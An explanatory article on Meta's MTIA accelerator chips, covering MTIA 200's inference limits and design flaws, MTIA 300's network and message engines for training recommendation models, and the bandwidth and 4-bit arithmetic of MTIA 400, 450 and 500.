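The engineers considered protecting only the most sensitive data, but could not find a good compromise between speed and safety. Checking the data in software was too slow. The teams that run Meta's apps could detect a sudden drop in advertising revenue, but the memory errors would have triggered more alerts than they could handle. Meta therefore turned on error correction for everything, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15%. The published results already include this loss.

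A newer memory standard, LPDDR6, may ease this trade-off. *Cerberus* (2026), a paper on memory protection, explains that LPDDR6 sets aside two bytes for system-level error correction with every 32 bytes of data.

Meta recovered some of the lost speed by running the chip at 1.35 GHz instead of the planned 1.1 GHz. Engineers tested about 3,000 chips at three speeds and found almost no increase in failures at 1.35 GHz. The 23% faster clock raised throughput in tests by only 5 to 20%, presumably because it does not speed up the LPDDR memory.

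The first power estimates were much too high. After six months in production, Meta cut the power budget for each rack by nearly 40%. The estimates came from models that engineers had not yet optimised for the chip, and all 24 chips in a server are very unlikely to reach peak load together. The smaller budget lets Meta install more racks with the same power supply.

Stress tests in 2024 also uncovered a design flaw. About 1% of the servers under test lost contact with an MTIA chip when its processing elements were fully busy, and about 0.1% of production servers running certain models had a similar problem. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the server's memory, but that data was stuck behind other transfers that were waiting for the control processor. Meta fixed the deadlock with a firmware update that moved the data into the chip's SRAM.

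Designing the chip in-house made such repairs easier. Meta released 23 firmware updates for MTIA 200 across its data centres in 2024, while it could deploy only one or two a year for GPUs from other companies. In an emergency, Meta can update every MTIA server within three hours.

Several features on the specification sheet turned out to be of little use. The chip's highest advertised speed is 708 trillion operations per second, four times its ordinary 16-bit speed. To reach it, the chip must use both 8-bit integers (INT8) and sparsity, a method in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero so that the chip can skip them.

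At Hot Chips, Maddury and colleagues reported that INT8 kept over 99.95% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic. But in production, only a few large layers ran faster with it, and whole models usually gained just a few percent. Sparsity gave poor results because the largest weight matrices are often the most important for accuracy, and many of them have too few zeros. A circuit for compressing weights also got little use because it works well on INT8 data but not on the 16-bit data that most models use.

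### Models that MTIA 200 could not run well

Meta designed MTIA 200 for inference, and The Next Platform reported that it could not do training (*With MTIA v2 Chip, Meta Can Do AI Inference, But Not Training*). Meta did use the chip to develop software for later training chips.

For recommendation inference, the limit is less clear. The heaviest of the nine models needs 1 billion operations per candidate, and Meta's heaviest late-stage models need about 2 billion. Coburn and colleagues contradict themselves on whether MTIA 200 can handle those. They first call 2 billion "unattainable" because reading the weights from LPDDR would take too long, but later say the chip should manage at least that many. They also report that it can run some HSTU models with more than 10 billion operations efficiently in small batches. The number of operations alone doesn't determine whether the chip can run a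 model efficiently, since a model can do a lot of arithmetic on data that fits in the SRAM. But the published results do not show a conventional ranking model above 1 billion.

Language models exceeded the limit much more clearly. Meta tested MTIA 200 with its own 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2 7B. The company wanted the first token of an answer within 600 milliseconds and each later token within 60. The chip met the first target and missed the second.

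At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 14 GB, so the SRAM can hold less than 2% of them, and the chip has to read nearly all the rest from LPDDR for every token. At 204.8 GB/s this takes 68 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit even without counting other reads or time spent waiting for calculations. Serving several users in one batch would produce more tokens per reading, but each user would still wait at least 68 milliseconds for their next token.

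Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic instead. A 1,000-token prompt, for example, requires about 14 trillion operations, which would take 79 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Even at a quarter of that speed, the chip would finish well within 600 milliseconds.

Llama 2 7B narrowly misses the second target. Storing its parameters in 8 bits, or dividing them between two chips, would cut the minimum reading time to about 34 milliseconds. Coburn and colleagues do not report trying either. They tested the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which also failed to produce tokens quickly enough.

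Neither remedy would help much with bigger models. At 16 bits, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, more than one chip can hold, and reading it in 60 milliseconds requires 2.3 TB/s of bandwidth. A dozen MTIA 200 chips together have that much LPDDR bandwidth, but they would have to exchange results repeatedly for every token, and the server has no fast network for this. The next chip, MTIA 300, has 216 GB of HBM, according to Meta (2026).

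## How did MTIA 300 move from running recommendation models to training them?

MTIA 300 is Meta's first chip for training recommendation models. Training spreads a model over dozens or hundreds of accelerators, which exchange large amounts of data at every step. Meta therefore gave the chip HBM, put twelve network interfaces in its package and added circuits that run the exchanges separately from the main computing grid. Meta says the chip was training recommendation models in production by March 2026. On one large model it communicated 3.9 times as fast as a GPU cluster. There is less evidence on whole training runs, mainly Meta's statement that the chip matches GPUs at a competitive cost.

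### Why training depends on communication

MTIA 200 could manage with a large SRAM and slow LPDDR because inference never changes a model's weights and can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction for every example in a batch. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors. The chip therefore has to keep each layer's results until the backward pass reaches that layer, and then it has to write new values for the weights.

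The embedding tables are also too big for one accelerator. According to *Two-dimensional Sparse Parallelism for Large Scale Deep Learning Recommendation Model Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the tables in industrial models typically contain trillions of parameters. One trillion parameters of four bytes each take up 4 terabytes, which would require the memory of 19 MTIA 300 chips. Meta's engineers therefore divide the tables among the accelerators. The model's ordinary neural networks are much smaller, so every accelerator keeps a full copy of them and trains it on its own share of the batch.

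With this arrangement, no accelerator can process even one example alone. A training step goes roughly like this:

1. Each chip sends the IDs in its examples to the chips that hold the matching tables.
2. Those chips look up the rows and send them back. Engineers call this kind of exchange, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, an AllToAll.
3. Each chip runs its copy of the neural networks on its examples and compares the predictions with what users actually did.
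4. In the backward pass, each chip calculates corrections for the embedding rows it used and returns them to the chips that hold the tables, in another AllToAll.
5. Each chip also calculates corrections for the neural networks, based only on its own examples. An AllReduce adds up the corrections from all the chips and gives every chip the total.
6. The chips update their parameters, and because they all received the same total, their copies of the neural networks stay identical.

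A third exchange, AllGather, gives every chip a copy of the data that all the others hold. Such exchanges are called collective operations, or collectives.

Bland and colleagues recorded the collectives in two of Meta's real training jobs, one on 40 chips and one on 256. Most of the collectives were medium to large. The jobs used AllToAll for embeddings, AllReduce for the corrections and AllGather for a calculation related to the model's error. AllToAll took the most time, in a variant that lets the amount of data differ from chip to chip.

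In a hypothetical case where each chip handles 2,000 examples per step and each example needs 100 KB of embeddings, every chip has to receive 200 MB before it can finish its forward pass. Most of this data comes from other chips, and about as much has to travel back as corrections. A faster arithmetic unit doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for these transfers.

### One AllReduce on four chips

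Engineers call the corrections gradients. The simplest efficient way to add them up is to arrange the chips in a ring. Bland and colleagues use a ring of four chips as an example.

Suppose chips A, B, C and D each have a gradient of four numbers. A real gradient would have millions, and each number here stands for a quarter of them. At every step, each chip sends one number to the next chip in the ring, and D sends to A. In the first three steps, each chip adds the number it receives to its own number in the same position.

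| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Chip D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 3, **4004** | **11**, 20, 30, 40 | 100, **220**, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, **3300**, 4000 |
| After step 2 | 1, 2, **3303**, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, **4044** | **111**, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, **2220**, 3300, 4000 |
| After step 3 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
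| After step 6 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |

The first quarter, for example, starts as 1 on chip A. B adds 10, C adds 100 and D adds 1,000, so after three steps D has the complete sum. The other quarters travel round the ring at the same time, and each chip ends up with one finished quarter. In the last three steps, the chips pass the finished quarters on and copy them without adding anything.

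Each chip sends six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient. In a ring of 40 chips it would send 1.95 times, so the amount of data grows little as chips are added. But the number of steps grows from 6 to 78, and each step adds a small fixed delay. The time an AllReduce takes therefore depends on link speed when gradients are large and on these delays when they are small.

The ring also requires some computing. At each of the first three steps, a chip reads its own numbers from memory, adds the ones that arrived and stores the result. On a GPU, small programs do this work on the same processors that train the model. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, leaves most of these processors free for training, but the few it uses are unavailable until the work is done.

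### The chip compared with MTIA 200

MTIA 300's compute chiplet has a grid of processing elements like the older chips, including some spares so that Meta can still use a chip with a few defective elements. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of a talk by Meta, gives the manufacturing processes. The speed, memory bandwidth and power figures come from Meta's specifications, as reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips*.

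| | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 3 nm for computing, 5 nm for input and output |
| Processing elements | 64 (8 × 8) | 72 (12 × 6) |
| Matrix arithmetic, 16-bit | 177 TFLOPS | 600 TFLOPS |
| Main memory | 64 to 128 GB of LPDDR5 | 216 GB of HBM3E |
| Main memory bandwidth | 0.2 TB/s | 6.1 TB/s |
| Network interfaces in the package | none | 12, at 800 Gb/s each |
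| Thermal design power | 85 W | 800 W |

Memory bandwidth rose 30-fold from MTIA 200 to MTIA 300, while peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose only 3.4-fold. As a result, when the weights are in main memory, MTIA 300 can keep its arithmetic units busy with a batch of about 100 examples, compared with about 860 on MTIA 200. Its peak speed in 8-bit formats is 1,200 TFLOPS, twice its 16-bit speed.

Power rose more than ninefold, so MTIA 300 offers only about a third as much peak arithmetic per watt as MTIA 200. Its memory bandwidth per watt is three times as high, and its 800 watts also power a network that MTIA 200 did not have. This fits the priorities Bland and colleagues describe, with memory and networking ahead of FLOPS. Nvidia's H100, the GPU they compare with MTIA 300, has a higher 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOPS but only about half the memory bandwidth.

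The larger memory also reduces communication. With 216 GB, each chip can take a larger share of the batch, so a job needs fewer chips. Each chip also does less AllReduce communication per example, because the size of an AllReduce depends on the neural networks and not on how many examples the chip handles.

Meta also gave each MTIA 300 its own CPU, whereas twelve MTIA 200 chips share one. Meta says this lets the CPU take over some of the demanding calculations that update the parameters.

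### Network interfaces inside the package

MTIA 300's two network chiplets can read and write the chip's memory directly. In a typical GPU server, data for another server crosses a PCIe link, the standard connection between a computer's components, to reach a separate network card. Each chiplet has six interfaces that use RDMA, which copies data from one machine's memory to another's without involving their CPUs.

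Krishnamurthy and Bland argue that this removes a bottleneck in traditional GPU systems, where they say the CPU has to mediate between the accelerator and the network. That somewhat exaggerates the difference, because programs on Nvidia's GPUs can already give work directly to the network card, as Bland and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the communication software. The clearer advantages are that the data avoids the PCIe link and that the chip has far more network bandwidth.

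The interfaces serve two networks, a faster scale-up network that connects the 16 chips in a rack and a slower scale-out network that connects the racks. Both use standard Ethernet, which many companies supply, instead of a proprietary connection such as Nvidia's NVLink. Patil's *Co-Designing MTIA's Communication Stack* attributes this choice to Ethernet's maturity and openness. Because the interfaces are identical, Meta can wire any of them to either network and later change how many serve each one without changing the chip.

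This flexibility largely explains why published figures for the scale-up network differ. Each interface carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second in each direction. Bland and colleagues describe an initial setup with eight interfaces for scale-up (800 GB/s), two for scale-out (200 GB/s) and two in reserve. Krishnamurthy and Bland give up to 1 TB/s for scale-up and 200 GB/s for scale-out, which would use all twelve. Meta counts bandwidth in one direction only, so its figures need to be doubled when comparing them with those of companies that count both.

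Bland and colleagues measured up to 940 GB/s in jobs that stayed within a rack and, by their description, used only the scale-up network. That is more than the eight interfaces in the initial arrangement can carry. They also say the scale-up bandwidth is 2.2 times that of an H100, which has 450 GB/s in each direction, so this too comes to nearly 1 TB/s. The simplest explanation is that Meta had connected ten interfaces to the scale-up network for these measurements, though Bland and colleagues do not say so.

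### Message engines and express doorbells

MTIA 300 has 16 message engines that run collectives without using the grid of processing elements. They sit at the edges of the compute chiplet, close to the memory and cache. Each has three parts:

- A small RISC-V core reads the list of operations in a collective and starts each one when the data it depends on is ready.
- A network unit passes requests to the right interface. Any message engine can use any of the twelve.
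- A near-memory compute unit copies data and adds numbers.

In our ring of four, the core on chip B would wait for the 1 from chip A, the compute unit would add it to B's 10, and the network unit would start sending 11 to chip C. Meanwhile, the processing elements could be multiplying matrices for another layer.

Together the 16 compute units can handle 2.8 TB/s, more than twice what the network interfaces can deliver, so they should be able to add gradients as fast as they arrive. The units accept numbers in FP16, BF16 and 32-bit FP32, but always add in 32 bits and round afterwards if necessary. This limits rounding errors when many chips contribute to a sum.

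In an article on training a large advertising model, Meta (2026) reports that predictions of clicks and purchases are highly sensitive to numerical changes and tend to get worse with careless low-precision training. MTIA 300's fast network makes it more practical to send gradients and embeddings in higher-precision formats.

Meta also shortened the procedure for starting a transfer. Normally, software writes a description of the transfer into memory and then sends the network interface a signal, called a doorbell. The interface has to read the description from memory before it can fetch the data. With MTIA 300's express doorbells, the message engine writes the description directly into the interface, which also serves as the signal. Krishnamurthy and Bland say this saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation.

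One interface can send 80 KB in the 800 nanoseconds that the removed step took. Removing it therefore saves little time on a 16 MB message, which takes about 160 microseconds to send, but much more proportionally on an 8 KB message, which takes only a tenth as long to send as the step did. Express doorbells require the interface to hold the descriptions in its own limited memory, which restricts the number of connections it can keep open. Bland and colleagues say Meta's workloads have not come close to the limit.

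### Planning a collective in advance

The Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL) controls the message engines. Engineers write ordinary PyTorch code, and HCCL turns each collective operation into a complete plan before the chip starts communicating.

The host CPU chooses a method for the collective, such as a ring, and divides the work among the message engines. It may use several rings, each for a different part of the data. For each engine, it then writes a list of sends, receives, additions and copies, and marks which must finish before others can start. It copies these lists into the chip's HBM. A control core then puts the collective in order with the model's other work and passes each list to its engine. The CPU has no further part in the exchange.

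HCCL also has to prevent data from arriving before the receiver is ready, because the sender would then have to retry after progressively longer waits. In one mode, the sending chip holds its first transfer until the receiver signals that it is ready. In some methods, such as a two-way ring, HCCL can arrange the later steps so that they need no further signals.

Preparing a collective takes time. In a test with a very small operation, Bland and colleagues measured 17.1 microseconds for copying the plan to the chip, 3.6 for handling timing events, 2.9 for dispatching the work and 1.1 for the message engine itself. In training, the CPU can prepare later collectives while the chip works on earlier ones, and the researchers found no delay from preparation in the jobs they checked. HCCL can also reuse a plan, which cuts the CPU's part to less than 10 microseconds.

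### Speed within and between racks

Bland and colleagues measured HCCL's bandwidth by running AllToAll, AllGather and AllReduce operations of different sizes on up to 128 chips. They ran each operation 100 times to warm up and then 1,000 times for the measurement. They left out the time for copying plans and dispatching work because it would usually overlap with computation in a real model. The figures are therefore close to the highest bandwidth the network can achieve.

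The 940 GB/s result applies to collectives within one rack. Larger jobs have to use the slower scale-out network, and the effect depends on the type of exchange.

In the hypothetical AllToAll described earlier, each chip exchanges 200 MB. Within one rack, this takes about 0.2 milliseconds at the measured speed. With 32 chips in two racks, half of the data must leave the rack, and sending 100 MB at 200 GB/s takes at least 0.5 milliseconds. With 128 chips in eight racks, seven-eighths must leave, which takes almost 0.9 milliseconds. The scale-up network is idle for much of that time.

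AllGather is affected much less, because every chip in a rack needs the same data from outside. Each of the 16 chips can fetch a sixteenth of that data over the slow network and share it with the others over the fast one. HCCL uses a method of this kind, and reached 838 GB/s with 128 chips. This doesn't work for AllToAll, because each chip needs different data. Meta's recommendation models spend more communication time on AllToAll than on any other exchange.

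### Computing and communicating at once

The message engines are useful only if the chip can compute at full speed while they work. Bland and colleagues tested this on 16 chips with PARAM, Meta's benchmark suite. They ran a matrix multiplication large enough to occupy the whole grid alongside 100 collectives in a row, and repeated the test with different collectives and amounts of data.

The multiplication slowed by at most about 0.5%, and the collectives ran about as fast as they did alone. Bland and colleagues think the slowdown came from the network interfaces and the processing elements competing to read the HBM. HCCL can avoid competition for the cache by keeping its temporary data in a separate part of it.

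Meta contrasts this result with traditional GPUs, which it says can lose over 20% of their computing speed during communication. GPUs plausibly do lose more speed, because a GPU running NCCL has to share its processors between computing and communication. The size of the difference is harder to judge, because Meta names neither the GPU nor the test behind the 20%, and Bland and colleagues did not run their own test on a GPU. GPU users can also reduce the loss. Many GPUs have separate copying circuits that can move data without occupying the main processors, and Nvidia's SHARP technology adds up numbers inside the network switches.

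The 0.5% loss also may not apply to all of a recommendation model's work. The reported loss of about 1 TFLOPS implies that the multiplication ran at around 200 TFLOPS, a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, perhaps because the test used a slower number format. More importantly, a large matrix multiplication depends mainly on arithmetic, while embedding lookups depend on memory. Sending and receiving at 940 GB/s could use almost a third of the chip's HBM bandwidth if none of the data stayed in the cache, which might noticeably slow embedding lookups running at the same time.

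### Small messages

An H100 still tends to be faster when the messages are small. Bland and colleagues reproduce a comparison from Meta's main paper on the chip, which its engineers presented at ISCA 2026. In that comparison, MTIA 300 had a particularly clear lead with 16 or more accelerators or with messages above 16 MB. They attribute this to its scale-up network, which is faster and connects 16 chips, compared with 8 GPUs in a typical H100 server.

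The weakness matters little for training recommendation models, where most messages are medium or large, but much more for generative inference, where chips may have to exchange small results many times for every token. Meta therefore used MTIA 300 to develop faster methods for small messages, partly in preparation for later chips.

In one method, the processing elements write their requests straight into the network interfaces, and a message engine only counts the completed transfers. Each request takes about 450 nanoseconds longer than one from a message engine, but the chip avoids the much longer delay of scheduling a separate collective. Bland and colleagues used this method to complete small AllReduce and AllToAll operations within a rack in under 6 microseconds. Most of that time was the round trip through the network, which software can't shorten. The drawback is that the computing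 grid must again handle some of the communication itself.

A second method suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The amount of data to send to each destination depends on which subnetworks the model chooses, so the CPU would ordinarily have to wait for that choice before planning the exchange. HCCL plans most of the exchange beforehand and starts it early. The message engine fills in the missing amounts when the processing elements signal that they are ready. In one example, the collective occupied its message engines for 123 microseconds but held up the computation for only 31.

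### Faster communication and faster training

Meta trained a production model with 150 billion parameters on 40 accelerators and found that total communication was 3.9 times faster on MTIA 300 than on "the equivalent GPU cluster". Because this was a real model, the result is better evidence of how the chip performs in Meta's work than the separate tests of single collectives. But Meta does not identify the GPU or explain what made the cluster equivalent.

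If the GPUs were H100s, faster links could explain nearly all of the difference. Forty H100s fill five servers of eight, so in an evenly spread AllToAll each GPU exchanges 80% of its data with other servers, typically over a 50 GB/s link. Forty MTIA 300 chips would fill two and a half racks. A chip in the half-full rack would also exchange 80% of its data with other racks, but at 200 GB/s, four times as fast. This estimate is rough, and its agreement with 3.9 may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the message engines help mainly by leaving the computing grid free, and that the advantage would be smaller against GPUs with faster links.

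Training as a whole cannot speed up by the same factor. Suppose a training step on GPUs takes 100 milliseconds, including 40 that the chips spend waiting for communication. If the wait becomes 3.9 times shorter and everything else stays the same, the step takes about 70 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If the chips spend only 20 milliseconds waiting, the speed-up is less than 1.2 times. Communication that already happens during computation doesn't add to the wait, so speeding it up would bring no direct gain.

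The best available evidence on whole-training performance is Meta's talk at Hot Chips in August 2026. ServeTheHome reported that MTIA 300 "achieves parity with GPUs at a competitive TCO" and that its memory bandwidth, cache bandwidth and specialised circuits made the forward and backward passes more than 1.8 times as fast. ServeTheHome did not identify the GPU or the operations that Meta measured. The forward and backward passes make up most of a training step, so a speedup of that size across all of both passes would be hard to reconcile with overall parity. The 1.8 figure probably applies only to selected operations, while parity describes the overall result.

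Parity would be a respectable result for Meta's first training chip, because its peak arithmetic speed is well below the H100's. It is less certain that the chip saves money. Meta published cost results model by model for MTIA 200, but it has described MTIA 300 as "cost-effective" and its cost as competitive, which could mean anything from a large saving to none.

The effect on power is also unclear. An H100 has a thermal design power of up to 700 watts, slightly less than MTIA 300's 800. If the two chips were equally fast, MTIA 300 would therefore be slightly less efficient on paper, but its figure includes the network interfaces, which draw power separately in a GPU server. A fair comparison would have to measure entire racks training the same model to the same accuracy, and use a newer GPU, since Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022.

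Meta has not moved all its recommendation training to MTIA 300. In August 2026 it described training GEM, its large advertising model, on thousands of GPUs. Meta says GEM has trillions of embedding parameters, which should suit MTIA 300, but also billions of parameters in its ordinary neural networks. These networks need a lot of arithmetic for each training example, and Meta chose to limit the chip's capacity for arithmetic.

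## How do MTIA 400, 450 and 500 turn the design towards generative AI?

MTIA 400 does arithmetic five times as fast as MTIA 300 and works in groups of 72 chips instead of 16, so it can run much larger generative models. MTIA 450 and 500 mainly add faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory bandwidth, which determines how quickly a language model can generate an answer. Meta optimised both chips for running generative models, and their gains for training are much smaller.

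Meta announced all three chips alongside MTIA 300 on 11 March 2026. By then MTIA 400 had finished its laboratory tests, and Meta planned to deploy MTIA 450 and 500 in 2027. Meta's specifications list MTIA 400's focus as "General". In a press statement, Meta said that all three chips could handle any of its AI work, but that it would use them mainly for generative inference into 2027.

### The four chips side by side

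These are Meta's figures, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, or a quadrillion operations per second.

| Chip | Thermal design power | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | 16-bit PFLOPS (BF16) | 8-bit PFLOPS (FP8, MX8) | 4-bit PFLOPS (MX4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 800 W | 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s | 0.6 | 1.2 | none |
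| MTIA 400 | 1,200 W | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| MTIA 450 | 1,400 W | 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 3.5 | 7 | 21 |
| MTIA 500 | 1,700 W | 384 to 512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The three newer chips have the same network specifications:

| Chip | Chips in a scale-up domain | Scale-up network, each way | Scale-out network, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 16 | 1 TB/s | 200 GB/s |
| MTIA 400, 450 and 500 | 72 | 1.2 TB/s | 100 GB/s |

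Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* gives the same values for power, memory and arithmetic. These values also match the percentages in the article Meta published with the announcement, such as 51% more bandwidth for MTIA 400 than for MTIA 300. The one small discrepancy is in MTIA 400's bandwidth, which Meta put at 9.4 TB/s at the Hot Chips conference in August, according to ServeTheHome.

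After MTIA 400, Meta's priority shifted from faster arithmetic to higher memory bandwidth. From MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic became five times as fast, while memory bandwidth rose by only 50%. From MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, bandwidth doubled, while this arithmetic became only 17% faster.

### MTIA 400: more arithmetic and larger groups

MTIA 300's memory was already fast enough for a fairly large language model. Llama 3 70B, which was too big for MTIA 200, takes up 140 GB in a 16-bit format. MTIA 300 could read all of it in 23 milliseconds, well within the 60 milliseconds per token that Meta had allowed in its earlier tests.

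MTIA 300 takes much longer than MTIA 400 to process long prompts. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 14 quadrillion operations for a 100,000-token prompt. At peak 8-bit speed, those operations take about 12 seconds on MTIA 300 and 2.3 seconds on MTIA 400.

MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets instead of one, but this explains only part of the gain in 8-bit speed. According to ServeTheHome, each chiplet has a working grid of 8 by 6 processing elements and a spare row. That makes 96 working elements, only a third more than the 72 on MTIA 300. Each element must therefore do 8-bit arithmetic almost four times as fast as on MTIA 300. Meta achieved this at least partly by putting more multipliers in the dot product engine.

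Two network chiplets sit beside the compute chiplets, as on MTIA 300. A fifth chiplet connects the accelerator to its CPU. It also contains the processor that controls the whole accelerator, according to heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*.

In March, heise online counted four memory stacks, but ServeTheHome reported eight stacks of HBM3E from Meta's talk in August. Eight is much more plausible, because each stack would then hold 36 GB and deliver about 1.2 TB/s, which is normal for HBM3E.

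The faster memory makes the on-chip SRAM less important. On MTIA 200, the SRAM was 13 times as fast as the main memory. Meta said at Hot Chips that MTIA 400 has 46 times the main memory bandwidth of MTIA 200 but only five times the SRAM bandwidth. The SRAM on MTIA 400 would therefore be only about 1.4 times as fast as its HBM main memory.

Meta has also kept features for recommendation models. MTIA 400 has two kinds of cache for embeddings, one of which keeps the most-used parts of very large tables close to the accelerator. A circuit in each processing element can collect 64 scattered numbers in one clock cycle.

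The network changed more. MTIA 300 divides its twelve built-in interfaces between the scale-up and scale-out networks. MTIA 400 evidently uses all twelve for the scale-up network, since its scale-up bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s is exactly what twelve interfaces can carry. Traffic to other groups leaves through a PCIe switch, at half the bandwidth MTIA 300 has for it. Meta gave up part of MTIA 300's integrated design to get a faster network within a much larger group.

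Together, 72 MTIA 400 chips have 20.7 terabytes of HBM, compared with 3.5 terabytes for 16 MTIA 300 chips. Meta can spread a very large model across the 72 chips and still have memory left for many users' conversations.

### Four-bit numbers

MTIA 400 is also the first MTIA chip with hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. Four bits can encode only 16 values, too few to represent a model's parameters directly. Microscaling (MX) formats, which the Open Compute Project has standardised, therefore give each small block of numbers a shared scale.

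In the standard 4-bit version, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale. Each number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and the chip multiplies it by the scale. If the scale is 1/8, the format stores 0.6 as 0.5, 0.1 as 0.125 and 0.02 as zero. A block of smaller numbers can use a much smaller scale and store 0.02 quite accurately. But a single large number forces a large scale on all 32 numbers in its block, and the smallest ones are rounded to zero.

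Including its share of the scale, each MX4 number takes up 4.25 bits on average, a little more than a quarter of the space of a 16-bit number. Meta says MTIA 400 supports "enhanced versions" of MX8 and MX4 but does not explain how they differ from the standard ones. The chip also has an 8-bit format for training, with one scale for each square block of 16 by 16 numbers. The square shape presumably helps because the backward pass in training swaps the rows and columns of the weight matrix, and a square block can keep its scale after the swap.

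### Why writing an answer depends on bandwidth

If a language model reads 100 billion 4-bit parameters for each token during decode, it reads about 50 GB of weights per token. The time this takes limits how fast a single user can receive the answer.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 50 GB | 5.4 ms | 2.7 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.017 ms | 0.010 ms | 0.007 ms |
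| Highest possible speed for one user | 184 tokens/s | 368 tokens/s | 552 tokens/s |

On MTIA 400, the arithmetic takes 0.3% as long as reading the weights. Real speeds would be lower, because chips don't sustain their peak bandwidth and must also read other data.

Using an accelerator for only one user would be very wasteful, so operators serve many users in a batch. With 50 users, MTIA 400 could in theory produce 9,200 tokens per second, though each user would still receive at most 184. Arithmetic speed would become the limit only at about 325 users on MTIA 400, 285 on MTIA 450 and 270 on MTIA 500.

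Users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token. The model has to read the whole cache to produce the next token. If each user's cache takes up 2 GB, fifty users add 100 GB to the 50 GB of weights, and each step on MTIA 400 takes at least 16 milliseconds instead of 5.4. Each user then receives at most 61 tokens per second, and the total for all fifty falls from 9,200 tokens per second to about 3,070. MTIA 450 would double both rates.

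In this example, MTIA 400's memory is full at 119 users, but it would take 325 to make arithmetic the limit. With 119 users, reading all the data takes 31 milliseconds and applying the weights takes 2. Batching therefore makes arithmetic speed matter more, but bandwidth remains the bottleneck when conversations are long. Short conversations have small caches and leave the arithmetic units with much more work to do.

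Meta uses vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, to manage the batches. It lets a new request join a batch as soon as another finishes, and it can run prefill and decode on separate chips. Meta could, for example, use MTIA 400 to process long prompts and MTIA 450 to generate the answers.

An operator can also make each answer faster by dividing the weights among several chips. With eight MTIA 400 chips, each reads only 6.25 GB per token, which takes 0.68 milliseconds. But the chips have to combine their partial results, typically twice in each layer, or 120 times per token in a model with 60 layers. If each exchange takes 6 microseconds, about what Bland and colleagues measured for small exchanges on MTIA 300, communication adds 0.72 milliseconds per token. The eight chips can then generate at most about 715 tokens per second, about half of what the bandwidth alone would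 allow.

Replacing these chips with eight MTIA 450s would halve the reading time but not the communication time, so answers would arrive only about a third faster. As memory improves, network delays account for more of the total time. Meta expects this problem to grow because reasoning models, AI agents and long conversations require smaller and more frequent messages between chips.

### MTIA 450: twice the bandwidth

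MTIA 450 has the same memory capacity as MTIA 400 but reads from it twice as fast. In the example with 2 GB per conversation, it still has room for 119 users and can serve each at twice the speed.

heise online suggests that Meta switched to HBM4, the next generation of stacked memory. If the chip still has eight stacks, each must deliver 2.3 TB/s, about twice as much as a typical HBM3E stack, which supports this guess.

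Meta also raised 4-bit speed by 75%, mainly for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of a language model has an attention stage, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward network with specialised subnetworks, called experts.

Batching is less effective for these models. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses eight, selected at random. A batch of 32 tokens will use about 163 different experts, so the chip reads about 20 times as many expert weights as for one token. Each expert it reads serves fewer than two tokens on average, so bandwidth is again the bottleneck.

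Arithmetic becomes the limit on MTIA 450 only when each expert receives nearly 300 tokens at once, which in this example requires a batch of about 9,000 tokens. Prefill can provide that many from a single long prompt. In decode, an operator would have to combine requests from thousands of users, which is easier when 72 chips share the experts and exchange tokens over a fast network. The extra 4-bit speed is useful when batches are this large.

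Other new circuits speed up attention. For each new token, the model calculates a score for every earlier token and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into proportions. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%.

The circuits that multiply matrices cannot calculate these exponentials. As matrix multiplication gets faster, softmax takes up a larger share of the total time. If an attention step spends 6 microseconds on multiplication and 4 on softmax, doubling the speed of multiplication shortens the step from 10 microseconds to 7 instead of 5. FlashAttention, a widely used method, works through the scores in small blocks so that the chip need not store them all in main memory, but the chip still has to calculate the exponentials.

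Meta says its new hardware eases these bottlenecks, but gives no measurements. The benefit should be greatest in prefill, where the model calculates scores for every token in the prompt. Decode would gain less on a chip with a full memory, because reading the caches takes so long.

MTIA 450 can also multiply numbers in different low-precision formats without converting them in software first. On MTIA 200, such conversions cancelled part of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic. Meta has added its own 4-bit formats, which it says preserve the quality of a model's answers and take up little space on the chip. It has not described these formats or published test results, so the claim about quality is hard to assess.

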